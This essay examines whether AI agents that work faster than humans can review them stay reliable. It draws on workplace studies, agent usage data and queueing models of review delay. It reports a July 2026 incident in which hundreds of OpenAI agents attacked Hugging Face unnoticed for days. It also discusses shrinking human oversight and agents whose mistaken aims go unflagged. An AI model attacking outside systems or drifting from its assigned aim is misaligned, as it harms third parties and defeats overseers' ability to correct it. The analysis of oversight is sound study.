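# AI agents that work faster than humans can supervise them, and whether their reliability must come from consistent goals

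## How do inconsistent people complete long projects?

An AI agent is a program, usually a large language model connected to other software, that carries out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. It may search files, write and run code, send messages, and choose its next step based on the results. Companies give agents increasingly long tasks, and the agents often work much faster than the people who check them. This matters for their reliability, which is the probability that a worker completes a task as its principal (the person or organisation that assigned it) intended.

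Much of the debate starts from the observation that people's preferences shift and conflict. Someone resolves on Sunday to finish a dull report before anything else, and on Monday would rather answer email. A committee votes for the less expensive design in March and complains in June about how it looks. Yet organisations full of such people dig railway tunnels and run drug trials that take ten years. The usual explanation is that people have help staying on course. Managers review the work, auditors check the accounts, and somebody fixes the errors they find. This is external correction, in which a worker's errors are found and fixed by someone or something else, such as a manager, an auditor, a test or a second program.

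The more human reliability depends on correction by other people, the more reliability an agent loses by working too fast for reviewers to check. If correction accounts for only some of human reliability, other remedies may be available.

### One turn of the correction loop

For example, a manager might lead a team of six on an eighteen-month project to move a hospital's patient records from an old database to a new one. She reviews the work every Monday. One Tuesday, an engineer who is tired of slow conversions decides that speed matters more than completeness and starts leaving out patients' previous addresses.

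The following Monday the manager opens a sample of converted records and observes that the previous addresses are missing. She compares this with the project's aim. To do so she needs a statement of the aim that has not drifted along with the team, and she has one in the contract, which requires every field to be kept in the move. She decides that the gap is worth fixing and intervenes by telling the engineer to stop and put the field back. The engineer then repairs the damage by converting the affected records again from the old database, which the hospital has kept running.

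Any of these steps can fail while the others work. The sample may miss the problem, or the contract may be too vague to settle the matter. The engineer may agree to change and then carry on as before. If the hospital has already wiped the old database, the manager will have nothing to restore, even after doing everything right.

How much she catches depends on her supervisory bandwidth, the amount of work a supervisor can examine and correct per unit of time. Suppose she can closely read 200 of the 5,000 records the team converts each week, or 4 percent. That is enough to notice a field missing from every record since Tuesday, but there is a 96 percent chance that she won't see an error in just one record.

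The manager has moods and bad weeks too. She can be as inconsistent as the engineer, as long as her lapses mostly differ from his and the contract stays the same from week to week. It also helps a great deal that the engineer works slowly, because a week of his mistakes takes about a week to undo.

### What studies of workplaces found

In real workplaces, this loop is often missing a step. Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues (2016), in *Noise*, found an example when they ran "noise audits" to measure how much professionals at two financial services firms disagreed. Managers wrote realistic case files, and about 70 employees at one firm and 50 at the other put a dollar value on the same few cases, without knowing that the study concerned reliability. For each pair of employees, the researchers divided the difference between the two values by their average, so assessments of $600 and $1,000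 give 400/800, or 50 percent. Executives had expected differences of 5 to 10 percent. The averages were 48 percent at one firm and 60 percent at the other, and people with five or more years on the job disagreed about as much as everyone else.

Kahneman's later book on the subject, written with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, discusses an insurance company. According to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*, the company's underwriters differed by a median of 55 percent in their prices for identical policies, and its claims adjusters differed by a median of 43 percent in their payouts for identical claims.

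These numbers are striking, but they mostly measure differences between people, while the debate is about inconsistency within one person. An underwriter who always quotes high differs from his colleagues but is consistent himself. In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman distinguished unwanted variation across a system of judges from noise within one person. The 2016 article also has some evidence of the latter. Software developers who estimated the same task on two separate days gave figures that differed by 71 percent on average, and when pathologists rated the same biopsies twice, the correlation between their ratings was only 0.61. Even so, these are judgments about prices, durations and tissue, which can vary from one day to the next even when a person's goals stay the same.

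Neither firm had noticed the inconsistency. Both had managers, but according to Kahneman and colleagues, neither had ever considered reliability an issue. One employee usually assesses each case, so the managers had no second assessment to compare with the first. The firms absorbed the cost of the inconsistency, which at one of them was in the billions per year, as implied by the executives' own estimates. Some of what looks like successful external correction may therefore be tolerance, since plenty of work survives many errors that nobody fixes.

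*Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised trial that tested, at least approximately, what changes when a firm adds the missing steps. The trial involved large Indian textile firms, and its sample was small, with 28 plants across 17 firms around Mumbai, according to *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*, a summary by the research network J-PAL. Consultants spent a month diagnosing both treatment and control plants. They then spent four more months in the treatment plants only, helping managers adopt 38 standard practices, including recording quality problems by type and analysing the records every day.

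Before the trial, 93 percent of the treatment plants already recorded their defects, but only 29 percent looked at those records daily or by type of defect, and none had a standard routine for acting on them. A faulty loom could therefore go on spoiling cloth for weeks, because the plants mended the cloth without fixing the loom. Checking and mending took up 19 percent of their workforce. With daily figures and a daily meeting, managers could deal with the loom the next day.

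Bloom and colleagues found that adopting the practices raised productivity by 17 percent in the first year. J-PAL reports that quality defects fell by roughly 50 percent (43 percent in the journal article) and output rose by 9.4 percent. The trial cannot show how much of this came from correction, because the 38 practices were introduced together and also included incentive pay, tidier floors and better stock-keeping. Weaving is also a short task that a plant repeats thousands of times, so it is quite different from an eighteen-month project.

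The gains also needed upkeep. *Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) found that, nine years after the experiment, the original plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, though they were still well ahead of the control plants. Among the most common reasons were manager turnover and directors' lack of time. Directors had too little time to supervise even though the looms ran no faster than before.

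Audits seem to work through a different mechanism. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. After the villages had received their funds but before construction began, he told a randomly chosen group that government auditors would definitely come. The other villages had about a 4 percent chance of an audit. The auditors would read their findings aloud at an open village meeting, a serious sanction in a small community. To estimate how much money went missing, Olken compared what each village claimed to have spent with his own estimate of the road's cost. For that estimate, his engineers dug core samples from the finished roads, and surveyors checked prices with suppliers and wages with villagers.

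In the villages without a promised audit, 27.7 percent of the spending on roads was missing, compared with 19.2 percent in the audited villages. The difference of 8.5 percentage points is just short of conventional statistical significance (p = 0.058). A broader measure that includes ancillary works shows a significant difference of 9.1 points, while one variant of the analysis for roads alone shows 4.8 points, which is not significant. Olken's own summary, an effect of about eight points, seems reasonable but is not firmly established.

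Olken concludes that the threat of an audit produced the effect, since officials bought the gravel because they knew someone would look. Auditors visited some villages both during and after construction and others only afterwards, and he found no significant difference between the two groups. If the auditors' corrections had mattered much, the early visits should have helped. The effect was strongest where the village head faced re-election within two years, and in those villages the estimates put missing spending at about 6 percent. This form of external correction operates mostly before any error occurs, and it depends on a worker who expects the check and cares about the consequences.

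Auditing also had clear limits. Nearly a fifth of the money still disappeared even when an audit was certain. The auditors reported problems in 90 percent of the villages, but these were mostly procedural, such as missing receipts, and seldom proved theft. Officials also gave more project jobs to their relatives, which the auditors did not examine. The effects of extra checks also don't simply add together. Olken also invited residents to village meetings so that more of them would monitor the project, but on average this made little difference to the missing money. *Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2020), which builds on his experiment, found that the residents' monitoring had a large effect in villages without an audit but none where an audit was under way.

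An official who pads an invoice has a different aim from the government's and may pursue it very steadily, so he isn't being inconsistent. The experiment as a whole therefore shows that outside checks can restrain a worker with the wrong aim, but it provides little evidence about a worker whose aim keeps changing.

### Working alone, and failing under supervision

Some people complete long projects with little supervision. In 1986 Andrew Wiles, a mathematician at Princeton, began working on Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. For most of the next seven years he told almost nobody. No manager reviewed the project or set its milestones. In June 1993 he announced a proof.

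External correction alone cannot easily explain how Wiles completed his proof. He plainly had goal retention, which means pursuing the same assigned goal from the start of a task to its end, although he had assigned this one to himself. He must also have done a great deal of self-correction, which means detecting and repairing his own errors without outside help. Mathematics is unusually well suited to self-correction because a careful worker can test each step of a proof without asking for anyone's opinion, whereas a civil servant drafting a housing policy has no comparable test.

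After Wiles announced his proof in June 1993, referees began checking the manuscript, and questions from Nicholas Katz, a colleague at Princeton, exposed a gap that Wiles had missed. Wiles closed it in September 1994 with help from his former student Richard Taylor. So this famous solo project needed outside correction at the end, after years of needing very little. The example also reflects a selection effect, because people who spend seven years alone on a problem and get nowhere do not become well known.

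Other projects have gone badly despite heavy supervision. Berlin's Brandenburg airport had a supervisory board, a long chain of contractors and public building inspectors. In May 2012, less than four weeks before the planned opening, the operator called it off because the fire-protection system was not fit for approval. Observation and comparison exposed the fault late, but in time to keep passengers out of an unsafe building. The repair took eight years, and the airport opened in October 2020.

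Supervision explains part of human reliability, but nobody has a good estimate of how much. The nearest figure comes from Bloom and Lemos, who reviewed a decade of surveys of management practices and attributed about a quarter of productivity gaps, within and between countries, to those practices, a result they call preliminary. Productivity is also not the same as reliability, and management covers much more than catching errors. Skill, self-correction, slack and the worker's own attachment to the goal probably account for much of the reliability that supervision doesn't explain.

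### Which kind of consistency?

People who say that an agent must be "consistent" to work unsupervised may mean that it needs goal retention, or they may mean that it needs preference coherence, which is more demanding. Preference coherence is having preferences that satisfy the axioms of expected-utility theory, such as transitivity (anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C) and completeness (any two options can be compared). Wiles needed goal retention to finish his proof, but intransitive preferences among restaurants would not have stopped him. An agent could also rank every possible outcome coherently and still lose track of its instructions halfway through a task.

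Neither property supplies the right goal. Kahneman and colleagues give the example of a bathroom scale that always reads exactly four pounds too low, so it has no noise but is wrong every time. Similarly, an agent that holds a slightly mistaken goal for a month will do slightly mistaken work all month. But a worker with the wrong goal may still complete the task as intended for as long as that goal and the intended one call for the same actions, as when the village official buys the gravel because the auditors are coming. Reliability also means carrying out whatever the principal intends, so if the plan is harmful, a reliable worker makes the harm more certain.

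It is uncertain how far the human evidence applies to AI agents. Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, are fairly hopeful. They want engineers to borrow from organisations that run dangerous operations with very few accidents, for instance their commitment to detecting, containing and recovering from errors. They also warn that a system of agents cannot simply copy the structure of a human organisation, and that monitoring takes more resources as the system grows, as it does in a firm. They distinguish internal ways of managing agents, such as self-critique, from external ones, such as verification and human feedback. They count debate between agents as internal, but on the definition used here, a second agent that catches the first one's mistake is external correction. Deterrence may be the hardest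 part to transfer, because Olken's officials had reputations and elections to lose, and it isn't obvious what would take their place for a program.

Speed is the other difference. The manager at the hospital could check once a week because her team did only a week's work in between. If an agent converts all the records in one afternoon, her next review comes after the project is finished. Either something else must replace her reviews, or the agent must work in a way that keeps them useful. One proposal is to make the agent itself consistent, so that it keeps to its goal, catches its own mistakes and rarely needs anyone else to catch them. Another is to use tests, monitors and other AI models that check the work as fast as the agent does it. Or people could keep their slow reviews and limit the agent's pace and the damage it can do between them.

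## How far do AI agents already outpace their reviewers, and what do supervisors do about it?

The speed of one AI agent differs enormously from the combined output of many, but people often blur the two when they describe agents as thousands of times faster than the humans who check them. If a single agent converting the hospital's records were that fast, the manager could hire a hundred more reviewers and they would still see only a small fraction of its work. If it were twenty times faster, she might manage with a bigger sample and some good tests.

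### One agent or a thousand

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An English token averages about three-quarters of a word, so an agent that generates 100 tokens a second writes about 4,500 words a minute. That is about 19 times as fast as an adult reads, which is about 240 words a minute.

The 100 tokens are a round number, and even the same model can run at different speeds. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, mentions a fast mode that generates output 2.5 times faster than the regular version. That would raise the ratio above to about 47. At the regular speed, it would take at least 54 agents, all writing without a pause, to push the ratio past a thousand.

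| Agents, each writing 100 tokens a second | Words per minute | Multiple of one person's reading speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,500 | 19 |
| 6 | 27,000 | 113 |
| 19 | 85,500 | 356 |
| 1,000 | 4,500,000 | 18,750 |

The rows for 6 and 19 agents match conditions at Anthropic, which probably uses agents more heavily than almost any other employer. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive agents, meaning those that an employee directs, worked six hours for every hour employees worked. In the company's research organisations the ratio was 19 to 1, according to *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* (Financial Express).

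Elsewhere, people seem to run few agents at once. According to jellyfishresearch, in *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency*, 84 percent of users run only one or two agents at a time, and even people who use several spend 80 percent of their time with a single one. One explanation it offers is that people reach the limit of their attention when they manage more than two agents at once. The research comes from a software vendor, and the figures may not hold for long because habits are changing quickly.

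All the ratios in the table also assume that agents never stop writing, but real agents stop often. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, each user prompt led to about ten actions and 2,400 words of output, which would take ten minutes to read. In the autonomy study, the median turn (the time between Claude starting work and stopping) lasted about 45 seconds. Together, these figures make the agent about 13 times faster than its reader. That is close to the calculated 19, though it is only a rough check because it compares an average from one study with a median from another.

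Agents also produce less text in total than their speeds suggest. Wilmers and colleagues say that even non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their Claude agents produce. That is 20 hours of a 40-hour week, or nearly 290,000 words. Nobody could read that much and also do their job, but one person could read twice as much in a full work week. Technical staff presumably have more to read.

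However, checking can take more or less work than reading, so a ratio of words can make the supervisor's position look worse or better than it is. The hospital manager has to compare the new record with the old one to see that a previous address is missing. But much of what an agent writes is intermediate work that a reviewer can skip if the final result is easy to test.

Agents' speed can also be compared with how long people would take to do the same work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how a routine upgrade crashed tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the cause and confirmed a fix in about two hours, while a person would normally have needed two to three days. Assuming eight-hour workdays, Claude was 8 to 12 times faster. In April 2026, Claude also shipped more than 800 fixes for a class of software errors, which the supervising engineer thought would have taken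 a human four years. If Claude needed the whole month, it was about 48 times faster.

In a third example, agents working on an open problem in AI safety closed 97 percent of a performance gap, while two researchers had closed about 23 percent in roughly a week. But the agents spent 800 cumulative hours on it, perhaps ten times what the researchers spent, so their result came partly from the extra hours. The company picked these examples from tasks where Claude did well, and even so none of them comes near a factor of a thousand.

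### The part that stays slow

A faster worker doesn't speed up the whole job by the same amount. Gene Amdahl, a computer architect, made this point in 1967 about adding processors to a computer. If a fraction *p* of a job becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays as it was, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose a change to a hospital's software takes ten hours: six for a developer to write it, two for a colleague to review it, and two for tests and sign-offs. An agent that writes 20 times faster cuts the six hours to 18 minutes, so the whole job takes 4.3 hours and is done 2.3 times faster. An agent that writes a thousand times faster saves less than 18 minutes more. As long as review, tests and sign-offs still take four hours, no agent can make the whole job more than 2.5 times faster.

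Some work stays slow because physical processes take time or because people have chosen to make it slow. Cells in a dish divide no faster than before, and a trial that follows patients for five years still takes five years. Anthropic's own examples are a drug's effects over decades of use, which take decades to observe, and an election, which can't be held before the constitution allows it. Agents working on such problems spend a lot of time waiting for results, and supervisors can use that time to review the work done so far.

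Human review differs from other slow steps because an organisation can remove it. Anthropic says it has already run into Amdahl's law, with human code review becoming a new bottleneck as the company produced more code. By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, but reviewers still have to check the extra code whatever its quality.

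The agents' waiting time supports the same conclusion. Claude spends around 80 percent of interactive session time waiting for human input, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older*. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) instead gives the figure as 80 percent of session *delays*, which would be a weaker claim. If TechRadar's version is right, Amdahl's formula implies that an infinitely fast Claude would shorten the average session by only a fifth. Some of the waiting surely does no harm, as when an employee goes to lunch or turns to another agent. Still, the figure suggests that faster models alone would not make these sessions much more productive, and that a company in a hurry will look for ways to make its agents wait less.

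### How one company kept up

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows an unnamed software company that had several hundred engineers and put no limit on their use of AI tools. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to double their productivity within twelve months using AI. The official measure was merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of proposed code changes, which a colleague usually reviews before they enter the shared codebase.

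The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and accounted for company-wide trends by looking at colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed over the same months. The average active developer's pull requests more than doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 a month by April 2026.

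Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer began using AI, and doubled only after about nine months of use. Because developers chose when and how much to use the tools, nobody can say exactly how much of the increase AI caused. He and colleagues prefer a cautious estimate of 1.46 times, which removes the effect of anything that affected the whole company in a given month. When they checked whether developers had met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, they found that the median pull request had grown from 35 changed lines to 61.

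The company had also hired more people, so its total volume of pull requests grew even more, to 3.1 times the early-2025 level. The number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to review.

The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89 percent to 68 percent. Over the same period, the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19 percent to about 84 percent. The remaining human reviews were also less likely to include a comment. The share of pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote at least one comment fell from about 39 percent to about 21 percent, while the share approved without any comment stayed at about half.

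The percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests was also growing. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, the company had about 310 by April 2026. At the reported shares, about 11 of the original 100 had no human review, compared with about 99 of the 310, a roughly ninefold increase. The number with a written human comment rose from about 39 to about 65, only slightly faster than the number of reviewers did. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout.

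That last number may be the best available measure of supervisory bandwidth in this setting. When their load doubled, reviewers commented about as much as before and clicked "approve" about twice as often. Careful review didn't get faster either. Before the surge in volume, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a commented review took at least 63 hours from the first code to the end of the process. This rose to about 114 hours at the peak and was still about 73 in 2026. The company's overall times did recover, because more and more work bypassed careful human review. Late in the period, the company also began to let some pull requests through with an AI review and automatic approval.

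Reviewers don't seem to have given AI-written code less scrutiny than other code. By the end, the company attributed about 90 percent of pull requests to AI. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, those written by AI were no less likely to get a human review than the others. The AI-written ones took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to decision, and they drew slightly more comments. So people who reviewed AI-written code may have done so fairly carefully, even as the share of code that anyone reviewed fell.

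### Why a steady revert rate says little about quality

He and colleagues found little sign that the missing human reviews let more bad code through. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91 percent to 85 percent, which the researchers call essentially flat. The share that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, declined slightly.

The merge rate is weak evidence of code quality because it measures the same approval process that had become more lenient. The revert rate seems more reliable because it reflects what happened afterwards, but it depends on somebody noticing a problem, and fewer people at this company were looking. The textile plants in Mumbai also recorded their defects, but few plants checked the records often enough to find the faulty loom. A low revert rate can mean that the code is good, or that its faults would only be found through careful reading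 or a serious failure.

Developers also often fix bad code instead of removing it. Bug fixes per developer rose to 2.6 times their earlier level, while pull requests in general rose to 1.8 times. The researchers can't tell whether these fixes repaired old faults or new ones introduced by AI. They also checked whether developers opened a bug fix in the same part of the codebase within a week or two of merging AI-written code. Developers did so more often than after merging other code, but they also opened more new features, and the difference between the two was negligible. This check would miss a bug that a different developer fixed, or one that surfaced three months later.

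He and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits, and add that a growing number of pull requests dilutes the share of reverts and that the company may have labelled safer changes as AI-written more readily. They claim to have found evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right but is a much weaker claim than unchanged quality. Even if the error rate stayed the same, there would be about three times as many errors a month once the company had three times as many pull requests, so somebody would have had to find and fix more of them to keep unfixed errors from accumulating faster.

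The company is also a single, unusually enthusiastic case, and it makes software. Programmers have tests, a record of every change and an easy way to undo most changes. A firm that tripled its output of contracts or medical summaries while reviewing a smaller share of them would have fewer of these protections.

### Supervising an agent while it works

Code review happens after an agent finishes a piece of work, but users can also supervise it while it works. By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action, but users can switch on automatic approval so that it continues without asking. In the autonomy study, people with fewer than 50 sessions of experience did this in about 20 percent of sessions, and by 750 sessions they did it in over 40 percent.

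Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets the combination to mean that, with experience, people stop approving each step and instead watch the work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, because a new user who must approve each action can stop it by refusing permission and so has little reason to interrupt.

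But the interruptions don't measure how much people miss, because nobody counted the errors that should have led to an interruption and did not. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17 percent came from users who found Claude slow, stuck or excessive, and 7 percent from users who had enough help to carry on without it. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more steering.

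How long the agent runs also affects supervision. A person can easily watch a 45-second turn, but someone who starts a 45-minute run is probably doing something else before it ends. The 99.9th percentile turn length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then declined somewhat. Only one turn in a thousand is this long, so these figures reflect where ambitious users are heading more than ordinary use.

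Human involvement was also lowest on the most complicated work. Anthropic looked separately at tool calls, the individual actions that customers' own agents take through its models. Humans were involved in some way in 87 percent of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing one line of code, but in only 67 percent on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step becomes less practical as the steps multiply, so people supervise most closely the tasks that probably need it least. Claude classified the calls and tended to see human involvement where there was none, so the true figures may be lower.

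Agents make up for some of the missing supervision by asking questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than humans interrupted it. 35 percent of its stops were to offer the user a choice between approaches, and 11 percent were to get approval before acting. These stops bring a human back in when they might not have been watching, but they can only help with problems the agent recognises. An agent that has settled on the wrong aim without doubting it won't stop to ask about it, and Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

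Anthropic also found that human interventions per session among its own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. These results are consistent with the agent needing less correction, but Claude also judged which sessions had succeeded, so an error that both the agent and its judge missed would count as a success with no intervention.

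### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue sets in when people have to approve so many requests, nearly all harmless, that they stop reading them. In the coding data, a typical session has about four prompts, each followed by about ten actions, so a user who approved every action would face some 40 requests. Expert users would face more than novices, because each of their prompts sets off about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output from Claude, compared with about five actions and 600 words for a novice's prompt. After a few days of this, many people will press "yes" out of habit or turn the requests off.

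The growth in automatic approval and the uncommented approvals at He and colleagues' company both fit this account, but neither proves it. Users may turn on automatic approval because the agent's past work gives them some reason to trust it, and Anthropic notes that new users start with manual approval only because it is the default. Reviewers may approve without comment because an AI tool has already flagged the problems. Reviewers were also approving larger changes than before, which is slight evidence against these more charitable explanations, though even a large change can be fine.

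He and colleagues connect their findings to older warnings from automation research that people come to rely too much on a system when they can't keep up with it. They also cite developers who describe reviewing AI output as "an endless stream of AI slop". Both Anthropic and He and colleagues worked from records of ordinary use, which show that someone approved a change but not whether that person had read it. To measure fatigue directly, a researcher would have to plant known errors among the requests and count how many of the errors people catch as the requests mount up.

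Anthropic argues against rules that require people to approve every action, because it says they create friction without necessarily making anything safer. It has a commercial reason to dislike such rules, but the evidence mostly supports it on this point. Required approval catches few mistakes if reviewers have stopped reading what they approve. The same evidence weakens the case for Anthropic's preferred alternative, in which people monitor agents and intervene when it matters, since this also relies on human attention.

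He and colleagues suggest that companies set targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, alongside their targets for output. They also suggest that companies decide in advance which changes may go through without human review and track the code that people no longer examine, so that any loss of review is at least deliberate. At the company they studied, the written target covered only the number of merged pull requests, which rose as planned.

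### Managing agents instead of reading their work

Supervisors can also try to increase how much they can oversee. Wilmers and colleagues found that Anthropic's employees responded to the volume of agent output with "meta-work", such as building tools that make the agents' activity visible and monitoring chains of agents. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* defines meta-work as setting up, directing and supervising AI systems, and reports that it rose from 10 percent of interactive AI sessions in autumn 2025 to 22 percent in spring 2026. Engineers said they were becoming leaders and managers of agents. The median employee spent 20 percent more time in meetings than a year earlier.

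These are shares of sessions, so they don't show how many hours people spent on supervision. Meta-work also includes more than correction. An engineer who starts five more agents is doing meta-work, but also creating more work that somebody must check. Building a dashboard can let people supervise much more work if it displays the right information, but they see only what its designer thought to include.

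People have also become selective about which decisions they keep. In the study of 400,000 Claude Code sessions, they made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what would count as finished, but only about 20 percent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. This is roughly how a good manager delegates to a trusted employee, and it saves people a great deal of attention.

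Reviewing the plan would not have caught the missing addresses at the hospital, however, because the engineer left them out without changing the plan. The supervisor would have seen a sensible plan to convert every record, and would have needed another check to discover that the records were incomplete.

### Nine days in July 2026

Supervisors sometimes fall behind for reasons that have little to do with how fast they read. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents run by the AI company OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find that its own agents had probably carried it out, or move to contain them, until 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, later investigated and reported that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents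 joined the attack.

Correction delay is the time between an error and when its correction takes effect. Here it was about nine days from the start of the attack to OpenAI's response. The attack had ended seven days before that response, so OpenAI could only restrain what the agents did next. At the rates in the table above, 1,200 agents could write more than 20,000 times faster than one person can read, but even a supervisor who could have read all their output in an afternoon would have needed a reason to look at it.

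## What happens to correction when work speeds up and review does not?

When agents work faster than a reviewer can check, she sees a smaller share of their work, and they do more of it before any correction takes effect. An organisation can fix either problem without fixing the other. Suppose a reviewer can check 60 actions an hour, where an action is one step such as converting a record or editing a file. A human worker takes 50 actions an hour, and a group of agents takes 60,000. At the pace of Anthropic's Claude Code sessions, about ten actions in 45 seconds, reaching 60,000 would take about 75 agents working nonstop.

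| | Human worker | Group of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Actions an hour | 50 | 60,000 |
| Share the reviewer can check | 100% | 0.1% |
| Further actions during a one-hour correction delay | 50 | 60,000 |
| Delay that would allow only 50 further actions | 1 hour | 3 seconds |

The reviewer can check everything the human does and have ten minutes of each hour left over, but she can check only one in a thousand of the agents' actions. That is far below the 68 percent of pull requests that humans still reviewed at the company He and colleagues studied.

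Hiring would restore the share of actions reviewed, since 1,000 reviewers could check every action, but it would do little about the delay. While a reviewer spends a minute reading a faulty action, the agents take 1,000 more. If agreeing on a fix and applying it takes the rest of the hour, the agents will have taken 60,000 by then, and all of them may have the same fault. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies a method from accident analysis to AI, lists the difference in processing speed between a human controller and the system among the possible causes of inadequate control.

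### How long an action waits for review

Comparing hourly averages makes the reviewer's position look better than it is. Actions arrive in bursts and some take longer to check than others, so a queue forms even when she has time to spare. In the simplest model of a queue, actions arrive at random at an average rate *a*, and one reviewer takes them in order at an average rate *m*, with review times that also vary at random. The average time from an action's arrival to the end of its review is then

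1 / (*m* − *a*)

For a reviewer who can check 60 actions an hour, this gives:

| Arrivals an hour | Average time until review is complete | Average number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 minutes | 1 |
| 50 | 6 minutes | 5 |
| 55 | 12 minutes | 11 |
| 59 | 1 hour | 59 |
| 59.9 | 10 hours | 599 |
| 60 or more | grows without limit | grows without limit |

Going from 50 to 59 arrivals adds 18 percent to the reviewer's work but makes the wait ten times as long. The last column follows from Little's law, a general result about queues: the average number of items in the system equals the arrival rate times the average time an item spends there.

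At 60 or more arrivals an hour, there is no stable average. At 61, the backlog grows by about one action an hour. With the group of agents, it grows by 59,940 an hour. After an eight-hour day, the reviewer would have 479,520 unreviewed actions. If the agents then stopped for good, she would need 999 working days to review them all.

The simple formula is a special case of one used by Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, a mathematical model of people reviewing AI output. In their version, the average wait before a review begins is

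*ρ* / (1 − *ρ*) × (1 + *c*²) / 2 × average review time

Here *ρ* is the share of the time that the reviewer is busy, and *c*² measures how much review times vary. Setting *c*² to 1 and adding the review time gives 1/(*m* − *a*). If every review took exactly one minute, *c*² would be zero and the wait before review would halve, from five minutes to two and a half at 50 arrivals an hour. Making review times more consistent shortens the queue but can't raise the limit of 60 reviews an hour.

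Errors that slip through review can lower that limit, because the same reviewers have to repair some of them. If one approved action in twenty comes back and takes four more minutes of the reviewer's time, the average action takes 1.2 minutes. At that rate 50 actions fill the hour, and even the human worker's queue grows without limit.

Occasional large repairs can also lengthen the queue even as the average task gets shorter, an effect that Bartolucci and Vivo call the variance wedge. Suppose a team receives a task every 100 minutes on average, and each one takes 60 minutes by hand. With AI, the team spends only ten minutes reviewing each draft, but one draft in ten needs another 400 minutes of repair. The average time the team spends on a task falls from 60 minutes to 50, but the average wait before it starts one rises from 45 minutes to 169, because other tasks queue behind the long repairs.

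The model also implies that a sensible reviewer checks less carefully as her queue grows, since each minute she spends on one draft delays all the others. She approves more low- and medium-risk drafts without reading them and spends less time even on some that look risky. The uncommented approvals at He and colleagues' company are consistent with this, so they may have been a reasonable response to the load rather than a sign of fatigue, though they would have let errors through in either case.

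An organisation can avoid an endless backlog by sending a smaller share of the work to review. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for routing AI output to human reviewers, shows that when the volume of work keeps growing and review capacity doesn't, the backlog can stay bounded only if the reviewed share falls towards zero. If the work doubles every year, the share has to halve every year. The alternatives, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), are to add delay, pause the less important agents or add reviewers.

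### How error builds up between corrections

The damage from a delay depends on how errors add up. As an illustration, suppose each action adds a small error to a running total, such as the estimated cost of a hospital's annual orders. Part of the error is systematic, with the same size *b* and direction every time. The rest is random, with a typical size (standard deviation) of *s*, and is independent from one action to the next. Errors accumulate until a correction resets the total error to zero.

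After *n* actions, the systematic parts add up to *nb*. The random parts partly cancel, because some are too high and others too low. If the random parts are independent, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add up to *ns*², so the typical size of their total is the square root of that, *s*√*n*.

In an hour, the agents take 1,200 times as many actions as the human. Their total systematic error is therefore 1,200 times as large, but their total random error is only about 35 times as large, because random error grows with the square root of the number of actions.

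Speed can therefore change which kind of error matters most. Suppose the systematic part of each error is only a hundredth of the size of the random part. After 50 actions, the systematic error has reached 0.5*s*, which is hard to notice beside a random error of about 7*s*. After 60,000 actions, it has reached 600*s* while the random error is about 245*s*, so a bias too small to notice in a person's work is now the larger part of the total error.

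In this model, the agents do no worse per action than the human. They make more errors because they do more work, and they do all of it before anyone intervenes. The hospital's team converted 5,000 records a week, so the agents would cover twelve weeks of the project in an hour.

Some of the assumptions favor agents. Copies of the same model, for example, are unlikely to err independently. If the random errors of any two actions had a correlation of just 0.001, the typical total after 60,000 actions would be about 1,900*s* instead of 245*s*, though after 50 actions it would barely change.

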